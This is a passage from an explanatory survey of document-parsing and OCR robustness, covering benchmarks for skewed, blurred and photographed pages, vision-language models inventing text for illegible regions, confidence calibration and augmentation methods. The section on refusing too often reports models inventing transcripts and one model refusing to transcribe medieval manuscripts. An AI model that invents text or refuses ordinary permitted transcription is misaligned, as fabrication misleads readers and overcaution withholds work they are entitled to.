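| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.6 | 66.5 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 61.3 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 92.1 | 88.7 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 81.3 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
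| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

PP-StructureV3 and Marker are traditional pipelines, and skew hurt them most. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are general models, and the other four are specialist parsers. Xiaomi-OCR-0 has the highest overall score, 95.24, while PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scores 93.19.

These results are probably better than one would get in ordinary use. Cui and colleagues corrected quarter-turns and half-turns beforehand, so the test does not measure how a parser handles a sideways page. They also recaptured illegible pages. The scanned pages are the closest to an undamaged baseline, but some are slanted or poorly copied, so losses measured against them may be a little too small.

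### How a tilted table goes wrong

PP-StructureV3 scored 79.1 out of 100 for tables on scanned pages, but only 25.3 on skewed pages. The receipt from earlier sections shows how a small tilt can cause such errors.

Suppose the table of items is 600 pixels wide and its rows are 40 pixels apart. If the receipt is tilted so that the right-hand end of each row is 40 pixels too high, each price is level with the item above it. That takes a tilt of only 3.8 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 40/600. A simple staged pipeline might then process the table like this:

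1. A layout detector draws a rectangle with level sides around the table. To include the tilted corners, the rectangle has to be taller than the table, so it may also take in part of the TOTAL line.
2. A text detector finds the words, and a recognition model reads them all correctly.
3. The last stage puts words at the same height into the same row.

| Row | Correct price column | Price column after grouping by height |
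|---|---|---|
| Heading | Price | 4.20 |
| Coffee | 4.20 | 3.80 |
| Juice | 3.80 | 5.10 |
| Soup | 5.10 | 5.50 |
| Cake | 5.50 | (empty) |

Every item now has the wrong price or none, although the recognition model made no mistakes. The usual table score, TEDS, barely reflects this. The penalties for the five wrong cells are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 1, a total of 3.25, and the tree has 18 nodes, so the score is 1 − 3.25/18, or about 82 out of 100. A real score of 25.3 therefore implies much worse damage, such as missing rows or whole tables. Turning the page by one angle would correct this example, but it would not correct a photograph taken from the side, because every row slopes by a different amount.

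Du and colleagues blame such failures on layout stages that assume rectangular boxes. Cui and colleagues add that pipelines often mistake reflections for the edges of page elements, which puts the text in the wrong order.

A direct reader uses one model for the whole page, so it has no boxes to misplace, but it can still mix up rows that slope. After writing "Coffee", it has to find the price at the other end of the row, and it may take the one from the row below. It may also skip a row, and with either error the output can still look like a tidy table.

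*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* gives examples of both kinds of error. In a warped price quotation, 40% of the payment was due on delivery of the hardware and 20% on acceptance of the project, but one parser put 20% next to the hardware. On a clean medical bill, the direct reader HunyuanOCR left out the cell with the total, $3,845.00, and widened the cell beside it from five columns to six, which hid the gap.

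DeepSeek-OCR 2, which reads pages directly, scored 28 points lower on skewed pages than on scans, while Xiaomi-OCR-0, which uses a separate layout detector, lost only two points. Training data may matter more than whether a parser reads pages directly or in separate stages. The first PaddleOCR-VL scored 77.5 on skewed pages, and version 1.5, which is the same size, scored 91.7. Cui and colleagues credit the latest version's robustness to training on many kinds of damage. They did not train a version without the damaged pages for comparison, so design changes may also have contributed.

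### New pages instead of public ones

PureDocBench, the benchmark in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, uses 1,475 new documents instead of public pages. Language models generated the documents as web-page code, covering ten fields such as medicine, law and logistics, and a browser turned the code into page images. The answer key comes from the same code, and people checked it.

The general model GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest average score across the clean, simulated and real versions of the pages, at 79.69. The average for all 58 models was 63.84. Overall, scores fell by 3.34 points on simulated damage and 11.61 points on real damage, but the losses differed between types of model. The clean averages in this table come from the individual scores in the paper.

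| Type of model | Number | Average clean score | Loss, simulated damage | Loss, real damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage specialists | 13 | 67.3 | 5.17 | 14.23 |
| Direct specialists | 19 | 68.9 | 4.14 | 12.99 |
| General models | 26 | 69.6 | 1.84 | 9.30 |

Damage also changed the ranking. TeleOCR, a multi-stage specialist, scored highest on clean pages (87.16) but dropped to 69.08 on the real captures. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from sixth on clean pages (79.97) to first on the real captures (75.73).

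Some of the loss on real captures comes from the 83 that reviewers found very difficult to read, most of which show long pages. Leaving these out raised the scores of 51 models by an average of 2.32 points, about a fifth of the usual loss. No model moved by more than two places in the ranking.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.94 points higher on the real captures than on the clean pages, which is hard to explain. A photograph of a page should not contain more information than the original, so the gain probably comes from something else, such as image size or variation between runs.

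The remaining errors can be serious even when they involve few characters. On a compressed screenshot, one model misread a subscription price of $99–499 a month as $39–$99. GLM-OCR wrote out one address twice and gave the wrong postcode both times, although it had read the postcode correctly on the clean page.

### Are specialist parsers or general models more robust?

The two largest tests seem to disagree. Cui and colleagues conclude from Real5 that small specialist parsers consistently do better than much larger general models on physically damaged pages, but on PureDocBench, general models lost the least. Possible reasons include how each paper measures robustness, which pages it uses and who ran the test.

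Much of the disagreement disappears if both tests use the same measure. Cui and colleagues compare final scores, while the PureDocBench result is about how many points models lose. Subtracting each model's average under the four harder conditions from its score on the scans gives its loss on Real5. The six general models in the original paper lose an average of 1.5 points, and the twelve specialist vision-language models lose 6.7. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, the best specialist overall, loses 1.9 points, and Gemini 3 Pro loses 0.3. By this measure, general models are more robust in both tests. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 finishes ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on Real5 because it starts about five points higher.

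Losses measured in points can also make weak models look more robust than they are, as the relative corruption error does. On PureDocBench, the older program OpenOCR lost only 7 points on real captures and TeleOCR lost 18, but each lost about 21% of its clean score. This effect does not explain the difference between the groups, because their average clean scores were within about two points of each other.

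The final scores still conflict. On PureDocBench's real captures, general models took the first six places, while PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 54.24, below the average of about 57. It had scored only 64.46 on the clean versions, so its low score evidently came mainly from trouble with the pages themselves rather than from the damage.

OmniDocBench's pages have been public since 2024, and Real5 uses new captures of the same pages with the same answers. A model trained on those pages, or on many similar ones, would have an advantage. The table compares clean scores on a later version of OmniDocBench, from the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report*, with clean scores on PureDocBench.

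| Model | OmniDocBench 1.6 | PureDocBench, clean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 96.3 | 64.5 | 31.9 |
| GLM-OCR | 95.2 | 68.7 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 92.9 | 70.0 | 22.9 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 95.8 | 75.9 | 19.9 |
| OvisOCR2 | 96.6 | 81.5 | 15.1 |
| TeleOCR | 96.9 | 87.2 | 9.7 |

All the models score lower on PureDocBench than on OmniDocBench, including Google's general model, although its two scores come from neighbouring versions. PureDocBench is therefore harder. The specialists' scores fall by 9.7 to 31.9 points, so at least some of them seem to depend on the kinds of page in OmniDocBench. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 86.1 on PureDocBench's clean academic pages, far above its average for the whole set. Those pages were new too, so its low average is more likely due to a lack of practice with other layouts than to memorised answers, though the scores can't rule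 out memorisation. PureDocBench may also favour general models with strong language skills, because language models wrote its documents and the text may be easier for such models to predict.

Another reason for caution is that Real5 comes mainly from Baidu's PaddlePaddle team, which also develops PaddleOCR-VL. The team chose the kinds of damage and the models to compare, and it could have trained its parser for similar conditions. It did publish a poor result for its older pipeline, PP-StructureV3, which came second to last. Xiaomi's parser has since beaten PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 under all five conditions, but this is not a fully independent check because Xiaomi used a layout detector from the same Baidu team.

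Other tests suggest that PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 is robust but that Real5 may exaggerate its lead. On PureDocBench, it lost 10.22 points on real captures, the second-smallest loss among the 13 multi-stage parsers. On Wild-OmniDocBench, which covers glare, blur, moiré and perspective distortion in real scenes, it scored 87.36 and MinerU2.5-Pro scored 87.33. The gap between them on Real5 was more than four points, although much of that came from the skewed pages. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* lists only specialist parsers for Wild-OmniDocBench, so these results don't show whether general models are better.

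Scores on Wild show that Real5's high scores overstate how well models read photographed pages. TeleOCR had the best Wild score, 88.53, and Xiaomi-OCR-0 reached 87.94, more than seven points below its Real5 result. A model's relative robustness can also differ between tests. Logics-Parsing-v2 had the smallest loss of the 19 direct specialists on PureDocBench's real captures, but came last of the ten parsers on Wild.

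Size may explain much of the remaining difference between general models and specialists. The general models in Real5 are nearly all very large, while most specialist parsers have four billion weights or fewer. PureDocBench includes several sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of general models, and the smaller versions' scores fell more on real captures.

| Qwen3.5 version, billions of weights | Loss on real captures |
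|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.84 |
| 2 | 10.32 |
| 4 | 9.98 |
| 9 | 8.42 |
| 27 | 6.15 |
| 122 | 6.29 |
| 397 | 6.42 |

Five specialist models with about four billion weights each lost between 8.7 and 12.2 points. Their average loss of 10.4 was close to the 9.98 lost by the general-purpose Qwen model of that size, so general training gives little clear advantage at equal size. Size alone doesn't guarantee a small loss either, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12.56 points and Kimi K2.6, with a trillion weights, lost 4.30.

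## When text cannot be read, do models say so or invent it?

Creases, blur and shadows can make part of a page unreadable. A model transcribing the page may then mark a gap, output obvious nonsense or invent plausible text. Invented text is the most dangerous, because a person who sees only the transcript has no reason to doubt it.

### Gibberish from older programs, sentences from newer ones

A conventional text recognition model processes the image of a line of text from one end to the other and picks characters from a fixed alphabet. The length of the line limits how much the model can output, and the model encodes little information about which words are likely. If the ink is faint, it may produce something like "T0TAI 1B.6O", which a person will notice is wrong.

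A vision-language model also draws on the words it has already written. A simplified rule for this multiplies each possible letter's probability based on the pixels by its probability based on the language, then rescales the results to add up to one. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the last letter of "Coffee" on the receipt could be an e or a c.

| Last letter on the page | Probability of e from pixels | Probability of e from language | Combined probability of e |
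|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged e | 40% | 99% | 98.5% |
| Completely hidden | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| Clearly printed c | 5% | 99% | 84% |

Knowledge of the language lets the model read the smudged letter correctly and fill in the hidden one, but it also makes the model replace the clearly printed c with another letter. Language offers much less guidance for a hidden digit in a price, but the model may still write a likely amount.

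Vision-language models and conventional programs do fail differently in practice. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two conventional programs on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic books. Only the vision-language models got stuck repeating text, added formatting code or switched to the wrong alphabet. Average accuracy did not separate the two groups. Kraken, a conventional program trained on similar books, had the lowest median character error rate (CER) in Arabic and tied for the lowest in Greek, while Tesseract, the other conventional program, did worse than most of the vision-language models.

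Karamolegkou and colleagues then altered characters in the text and rendered it as clean images, so a correct transcript had to include the alterations. With the most heavily altered Greek text, the median rise in character error rate was 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points for the vision-language models and 2.8 to 6.1 points for the conventional programs. This fits the idea that the models replace unlikely text with more likely text, though strange letter sequences may also be harder for them to recognise.

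A model can make a fluent error while still using the image. The researchers compared the probability of each piece of output with and without the picture. In Greek, the parser olmOCR 2 relied less on the image when it substituted a whole wrong word than when it confused similar letters. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the reverse was true.

When a model receives little visual detail, much of its accuracy can come from learned language patterns. DeepSeek-OCR has modes that compress a page into very few image tokens, the units in which the model processes a picture. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports that in these modes the model scores about 90% on natural text and about 20% on nearly random text.

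### The Uruguayan microfilm

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 document readers on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. It tested Qwen 3.6 both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 18 settings in total. The archive is mostly typewritten reports and other government documents. The microfilm scans have only black and white pixels and a lot of noise.

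| System | Median CER | Mean CER | Median word error rate | Mean word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% | 18.58% |
| Surya | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| DocTR | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
| Tesseract | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

On a typical page, Qwen 3.6 with reasoning makes less than a third as many character errors as DocTR, a conventional program, but its mean character error rate (CER) is slightly higher. Half of its pages have a CER of 1.72% or less, so the other half must average more than 20% to produce a mean of 11.17%. For whole words, however, DocTR's mean error is about twice Qwen's.

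Gardella and colleagues distinguish invented text from ordinary misreading. If a program reads a blurred e as a c, it has made a recognition error, because the image contains a mark that resembles a c. If it writes a plausible word that has no support in the image, or that the image contradicts, it has invented text. They found four recurring types of failure:

- Incomplete transcription: a model skips part of the page or starts repeating itself, often after a long row of dots.
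- Spelling correction: a model silently changes the original spelling. Qwen 3.6 corrected *avejas*, a misspelling of the Spanish for "bees", but left *permamentes* alone.
- Added text: a model writes words that match nothing on the page. Some models added extra people to lists of names, even when the lists were legible.
- Changed meaning: a model replaces a word with another of the same kind, such as one person's name or one country with another.

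The prompt told the models not to invent missing text and to write "ilegible" where they could not read the page. In one example, most of the models still wrote plausible words for a patch of noise with no recoverable text. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from learned language patterns rather than faint traces in the image. But most of the errors that changed the text's meaning occurred where the page was clearly legible, so cleaner scans would not prevent them all.

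Gardella and colleagues did not count how often each type of failure occurred, and the archive's privacy requirements limited them to models they could run on their own computers. The study therefore shows that these failures happen, but not how common they are or whether the strongest commercial models share them.

A low CER does little to rule out such errors. Suppose a 2,000-character report dates an arrest to 14 June 1975 and the transcript has 1976. That one wrong digit gives a CER of 0.05%. A transcript of the same report that gets every fact right but omits twenty commas has a CER of 1%. A historian searching for arrests in 1975 would miss the first transcript, despite its lower CER. Gardella and colleagues propose marking names, dates and other important facts in the answer key and scoring them separately.

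### Correcting words that are perfectly legible

Signs with meaningless words directly test whether a model reads what is there. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photographs to change MOTEL to MMOTEL and PULL to PULLa, but models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL".

Liu and colleagues built TextHalu-Bench, a set of 1,730 examples with many isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. The score is F1, which falls when a model adds wrong text or misses real text. People scored 96.8 out of 100, GPT-4o 45.3 and a small version of Qwen2.5-VL 48.3. Some pictures also have hidden or faint text, so word correction is not the only cause of the low scores.

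The researchers found that model layers that gave more attention to the text in the picture were less likely to favour the wrong word. To reduce errors without retraining, they took the internal state of the layer most focused on the text and mixed it into the final layer with a weight of 10%. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's score to 53.8, but an older model, LLaVA-NeXT, gained only 0.6 points.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* tested 15 newer systems on printed pages with about 5% of the characters altered. One version scrambled the inner letters of some words, as in "sdanartd" for "standard". On English pages, this raised the word error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points for the conventional programs Tesseract and docTR, by 0.13 points for Gemini-3-Flash, and by 6.9 points for InternVL3.5-4B.

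The paper attributes the differences to how strongly each system relies on language. It reports that olmOCR 2 restored the original word in 59% of its errors on scrambled words, but these were only about 3% of all the scrambled words because it copied most of them correctly. Gemini-3-Flash restored none, so a model can evidently be good at language without rewriting what it reads.

Altered words also caused mistakes elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on the original pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words on pages with scrambled ones. Telling two Qwen models to copy everything exactly, including any mistakes in the text, removed roughly 30% to 50% of the extra errors, but it also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

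### Training a model to leave gaps

A model may need training to recognise when the visual evidence has gone. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a test for this called KIE-HVQA, with 400 examples that include identity cards, receipts and prescriptions. Software blurs or covers characters in the answer to each question, and other AI models check which characters are still visible. The answer key puts every character into one of three classes:

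- Legible: the model must copy it.
- Partly hidden but recognisable to a person: the model must identify it as damaged and still include it.
- Unreadable: the model must leave a space.

In one example, the e in "Beautiful" is partly covered and the t and i are completely hidden, so the correct transcript is "Beau", a gap and "ful".

He and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion weights in two stages. First they fine-tuned it on worked examples that included reasoning about the damage. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour the ones with higher rewards. The reward is

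c₁ × S(unclear) + c₂ × S(clear) + c₃ × S(final answer),

where the c's are fixed weights and S is one minus the normalised edit distance between the model's text and the answer key.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the damaged word. The first leaves two spaces for the hidden letters, and the other three write "Beautiful". Counting only the final answer, the first scores 1 and the others each score 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. The training method subtracts the group's average reward, 0.83, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.096. This gives the first attempt +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so even a small difference in reward pushes the model towards leaving the gap.

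The table shows the average similarity to the answer key, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned and reinforced | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

He and colleagues describe the lead of about 28 points over GPT-4o as a gain in "hallucination-free accuracy", but the score measures similarity and does not count invented text. Fine-tuning alone put the model 22 points ahead, so reinforcement learning added only about six. GPT-4o's score of 22.78 on clear characters is suspiciously low for a model that reads ordinary documents well. The unusual answer format may have lowered its score, since only the other model had been trained on it. The trained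 model kept its ability to read undamaged text, scoring nearly the same as the original on three standard tests.

Guessing hidden text is sometimes more useful than leaving a gap. Most people would complete a partly hidden "Beautiful" correctly, but the visible digits of an identity number don't help them work out a missing one. If a model filled in the word and marked the hidden letters as a guess, it would preserve the information without misleading anyone.

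### Does confidence fall when the image gets worse?

Users could spot invented text from a model's confidence scores if the scores were calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues found that the calibration of image classifiers got worse as the images became more corrupted.

Vision-language models have an internal confidence, which is the probability they assign to their output, and a stated confidence, which is the number they give when asked. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the two on degraded images and concludes that small models' internal confidence reflects their errors but their stated confidence does not. Internal confidence can also be unreliable. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B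 had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about pictures but answered only 55.6% correctly, though it notes that the short answers may have inflated the confidence score. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B was highly confident about what it saw whether it was right or wrong, and that further training lowered its confidence on unanswerable questions.

Some current models are much better at recognising that they can't read something. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, November 2026) tested seven models on images that had lost detail, as happens when an online service shrinks a large picture before the model receives it. In one test, the models had to read random five-character codes. When the text was less than half the size at which a model could read half of the codes, no model read any correctly, and they rarely claimed to. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave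 high confidence scores in 98% of these cases, but they were confident that the code was unreadable, so software that checked only the score would have mistaken these answers for confident readings.

Questions about photographs were harder to handle because they were multiple-choice, so a model could always make a plausible guess. One answer choice was that the image did not show enough detail. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got wrong from the whole photograph but right when it also received enlarged sections, which suggests that shrinking the photograph had removed the necessary detail.

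| Model | Said it could not tell | Wrong with confidence of at least 70 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 43% |

The models admitted uncertainty at similar rates, but when they guessed, only the Claude models usually gave a low confidence score. Asking Claude again with enlarged sections only when it was unsure came within 1.4 percentage points of the accuracy of always enlarging. All the models ran at a low reasoning level, and the results may not extend to noise or blur.

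### The cost of refusing too often

A fair test of whether models invent text must also count the text they miss, because a model that left every field empty would never invent anything. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models to copy 200 handwritten Indian prescriptions into a form. Some fields had no corresponding text on the page, while others had hard-to-read text that a person had deciphered.

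| Model | Absent fields filled in | Difficult fields left empty | Clear fields left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7% | 22% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9% | 24% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 19% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 20% | 11% |

All four models invented text and missed text that a person could read. The two that invented least also left more of the difficult fields empty than the others did. But the models skipped many clear fields too, so only some of the gaps can be due to caution about bad handwriting. Claude Opus 5 filled in more absent fields than any other model, although smaller Claude models were the most careful in the test by Vohra and Xu, so caution on one task is evidently a poor guide to caution on another.

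*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that in late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to transcribe medieval English legal manuscripts and Grok 4.1 invented a transcript. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed three cases acceptably, returned nothing for two, and for nine wrote text that appeared nowhere in the manuscript. If Gemini had refused every case, it would have avoided the nine false transcripts but also lost the three acceptable ones.

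There is a mathematical minimum to how much a system must withhold to reach a given error rate. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and at most a share α of the released ones may be wrong, then, according to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

To cut its error rate from 24% to 10%, a system must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs. Starting from 42%, it must withhold at least 35.6%. These minimums apply only if every withheld answer is wrong, so a system with imperfect confidence scores has to withhold more.

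Instead of relying on a confidence score, a system can check whether small changes to the picture alter the answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, tested this on pictures of single words and short pieces of text:

1. The model reads the original picture and four copies that software has slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled.
2. The software discards any reading that is too long for the space the text occupies. At least three must remain.
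3. It releases the most common reading if at least half of the remaining ones match it exactly and the rest are similar enough.
4. Otherwise it withholds the text, which a person or a stronger program can then check.

The method released 89.5% of the readings that LLaVA-Phi3, a small model, made of 3,000 word pictures. Severe errors, those with a character error rate (CER) of at least 2, fell from 33.7 per thousand outputs to 0.3. Using a threshold on the model's own probabilities instead released almost the same share of readings but left 19.6 severe errors per thousand. Reading each picture five times took 4.5 times as long.

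The method was much less effective against ordinary mistakes. A model can make the same mistake on all five copies, so only 76.7% of the released readings were exactly right, compared with about 70% of all readings. By the formula above, cutting the error rate to 5% would require withholding at least 26% of the words, even with perfect detection. The strictest setting that Gong and colleagues tried withheld 32%, including some readings that the standard setting would have released.

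## Which training and adaptation methods help against noise and blur?

Networks trained on noisy and blurred photographs tend to memorise the particular kinds of damage used in training. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which networks trained on some kinds of blur still failed on others. Researchers have therefore looked for training methods that also help against unfamiliar damage. Other methods adjust the network while it is in use, or clean each picture before the network receives it. Most of the measurements below are from 2019 and 2020 and test ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. They are old, but they compare many methods on the same network.

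### AugMix

AugMix alters each training photograph as follows:

1. Software draws three random chains of simple operations. Each chain has one to three operations, such as rotating, shifting or posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels.
2. It applies each chain to the original photograph and adds up the three results, using random weights that sum to one.
3. It blends this mixture with the original, which gets a random share m.
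4. It repeats the first three steps to make a second altered copy.
5. The network classifies the original and both copies. Training rewards it for labelling the original correctly and for giving similar answers to all three.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the three chains change it to 80, 120 and 160, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mixture is 40 + 36 + 32 = 108. If the original pixel's weight, m, is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 108 = 104.8. A single long chain can distort a picture until its label no longer fits, so AugMix uses several short chains for variety and keeps part of the original.

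The fifth step uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far several sets of probabilities disagree. Write p₀ for the network's probabilities for the original, p₁ and p₂ for those for the two copies, and M for the average of all three. Then

JS = [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)] / 3,

where KL(p‖M) is the sum over all categories c of p(c) × log(p(c)/M(c)). Training minimises

classification error on the original + λ × JS,

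with λ a fixed weight. With only two categories, suppose the network gives "terrier" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 and 0.3 for the copies. The average is 0.6, the three KL terms are 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and JS is 0.137. It would be zero if the three answers agreed.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the variety of altered pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, one network had an error rate of 26.9% with ordinary training and 17.0% when each training picture went through one random chain of alterations. Adding the consistency term lowered the error to 14.7%. Mixing several chains gave 13.1% without the consistency term and 11.2% with it, which is the full method.

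AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4 and its mean flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2% to 37.4%. Clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.6%, though the long training run of 180 passes through the data may have contributed. The starting mCE of 80.6 is higher than the 76.7 in other papers, probably because the training code differed, so the improvement is a better guide to AugMix's effect than the final score.

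Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation that overlapped with ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur. The separation isn't perfect, because a posterised picture looks much like one with JPEG artefacts, as Rusak, Schott and colleagues point out in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). The next section covers how much such resemblances matter.

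### Training on noise

Ford and colleagues found only a small benefit from adding Gaussian noise to training photographs. Rusak and colleagues later got a much larger benefit when they started from a trained network, added noise to only half of the pictures in each batch, and tried several noise strengths. The best strength was a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is very strong noise.

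They also trained the classifier against a second, small network that generates noise, a method they call adversarial noise training. The generator learns which noise causes the most errors at a given overall strength, while the classifier learns to withstand it. The researchers kept using earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier would stay robust to older noise patterns. In its basic version, the generator changes each pixel independently, so it can't tailor the noise to a particular photograph as a crafted attack does.

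The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C. The third column leaves out the three noise corruptions because scores on those partly reflect training on similar noise.

| ResNet-50 training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | 12 without noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 46% |
| Gaussian noise, one strength | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 44% |
| Gaussian noise, the test's five strengths | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 45% |
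| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 44% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 47% |

Training on one strength of noise raised accuracy on the twelve corruptions other than noise by 4.8 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Under defocus blur, for example, accuracy rose from 39% to 47%. Training on the exact noise strengths used in the test gave better scores on noise but a lower average on the other twelve corruptions. AugMix beat both kinds of noise training on those twelve, but scored lower overall.

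Accuracy under fog fell by only about two points, compared with almost ten in the experiment by Yin and colleagues on the trade-off between frequencies. The clean pictures in every batch may have helped the network keep using low frequencies. Adding stylised photographs to adversarial noise training helped more. With a generator whose noise also formed small patches, this combination reached 55% accuracy under fog and 50.6% on the twelve non-noise corruptions, but accuracy on clean pictures fell to 74.1%.

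### DeepAugment, larger networks and more data

DeepAugment creates stranger pictures than AugMix does. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) took two networks that convert one image into another, one made for compressing pictures and one for enlarging them. They damaged both, for instance by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs. A photograph of a terrier passed through a damaged network comes out distorted but usually recognisable. The classifier trains on both the distorted and the clean pictures.

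The next table compares this method with others. The noise column averages the paper's three noise corruption errors, and the blur column averages its four blur corruption errors. As with mCE, lower is better.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | mCE | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| With speckle noise | 75.8% | 68.3 | 51.0 | 77.5 |
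| With ten times the labelled data | 77.6% | 65.8 | 62.7 | 73.8 |
| With AugMix | 77.5% | 65.3 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| With DeepAugment | 76.7% | 60.4 | 48.7 | 68.3 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 53.6 | 45.0 | 56.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 79.3% | 66.7 | 69.3 | 70.3 |
| With Instagram pretraining | 82.2% | 51.7 | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9% | 44.5 | 35.0 | 48.8 |

Speckle noise, which changes bright pixels more than dark ones, is not among the fifteen test corruptions. Training on it helped greatly against the test noises but hardly at all against blur. AugMix helped equally against noise and blur. DeepAugment was stronger against noise. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment worked better than using either alone, but accuracy on clean images was 0.3 points lower than with ordinary training.

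Larger networks and more data improved both robustness and clean accuracy. ResNeXt-101, which is over three times the size of ResNet-50, lowered mCE on ImageNet-C by ten points. Pretraining on Instagram, with roughly a thousand times as many labelled pictures as ImageNet, lowered it by another fifteen. In 2020, training the same network on pictures altered with DeepAugment and AugMix instead lowered mCE even further, although Instagram pretraining did more for clean accuracy.

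### From simulated blur to real blur

To see whether these gains apply outside the benchmark, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. The table compares error rates on these photographs and on ImageNet-C's simulated blurs.

| ResNet-50 training | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| Ten times the labelled data | 59% | 54.8% |
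| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

Every method that helped on ImageNet-C's simulated blur also helped on real blur, so the simulation had some value as a stand-in, but the gains were smaller on real blur. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error by 20 points on simulated blur and seven on real blur, while AugMix alone lowered it by 11 and about four. Extra data helped less on simulated blur, lowering the error by six points, but it kept a larger share of that gain on real blur, at almost four points. The two sets of pictures differ in their categories and in how blurry they are, so the sizes of the gains are only roughly comparable.

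The methods helped much less with changes unrelated to noise or blur. A network trained to classify North American shopfronts had an error rate of 27.2% on new photographs from the same region and 56.7% on photographs from France. AugMix lowered the error rate for France to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On photographs of clothing that varied in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much was hidden, most of the improvement under unfamiliar conditions was accompanied by improvement under familiar ones.

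### Re-estimating the stored averages

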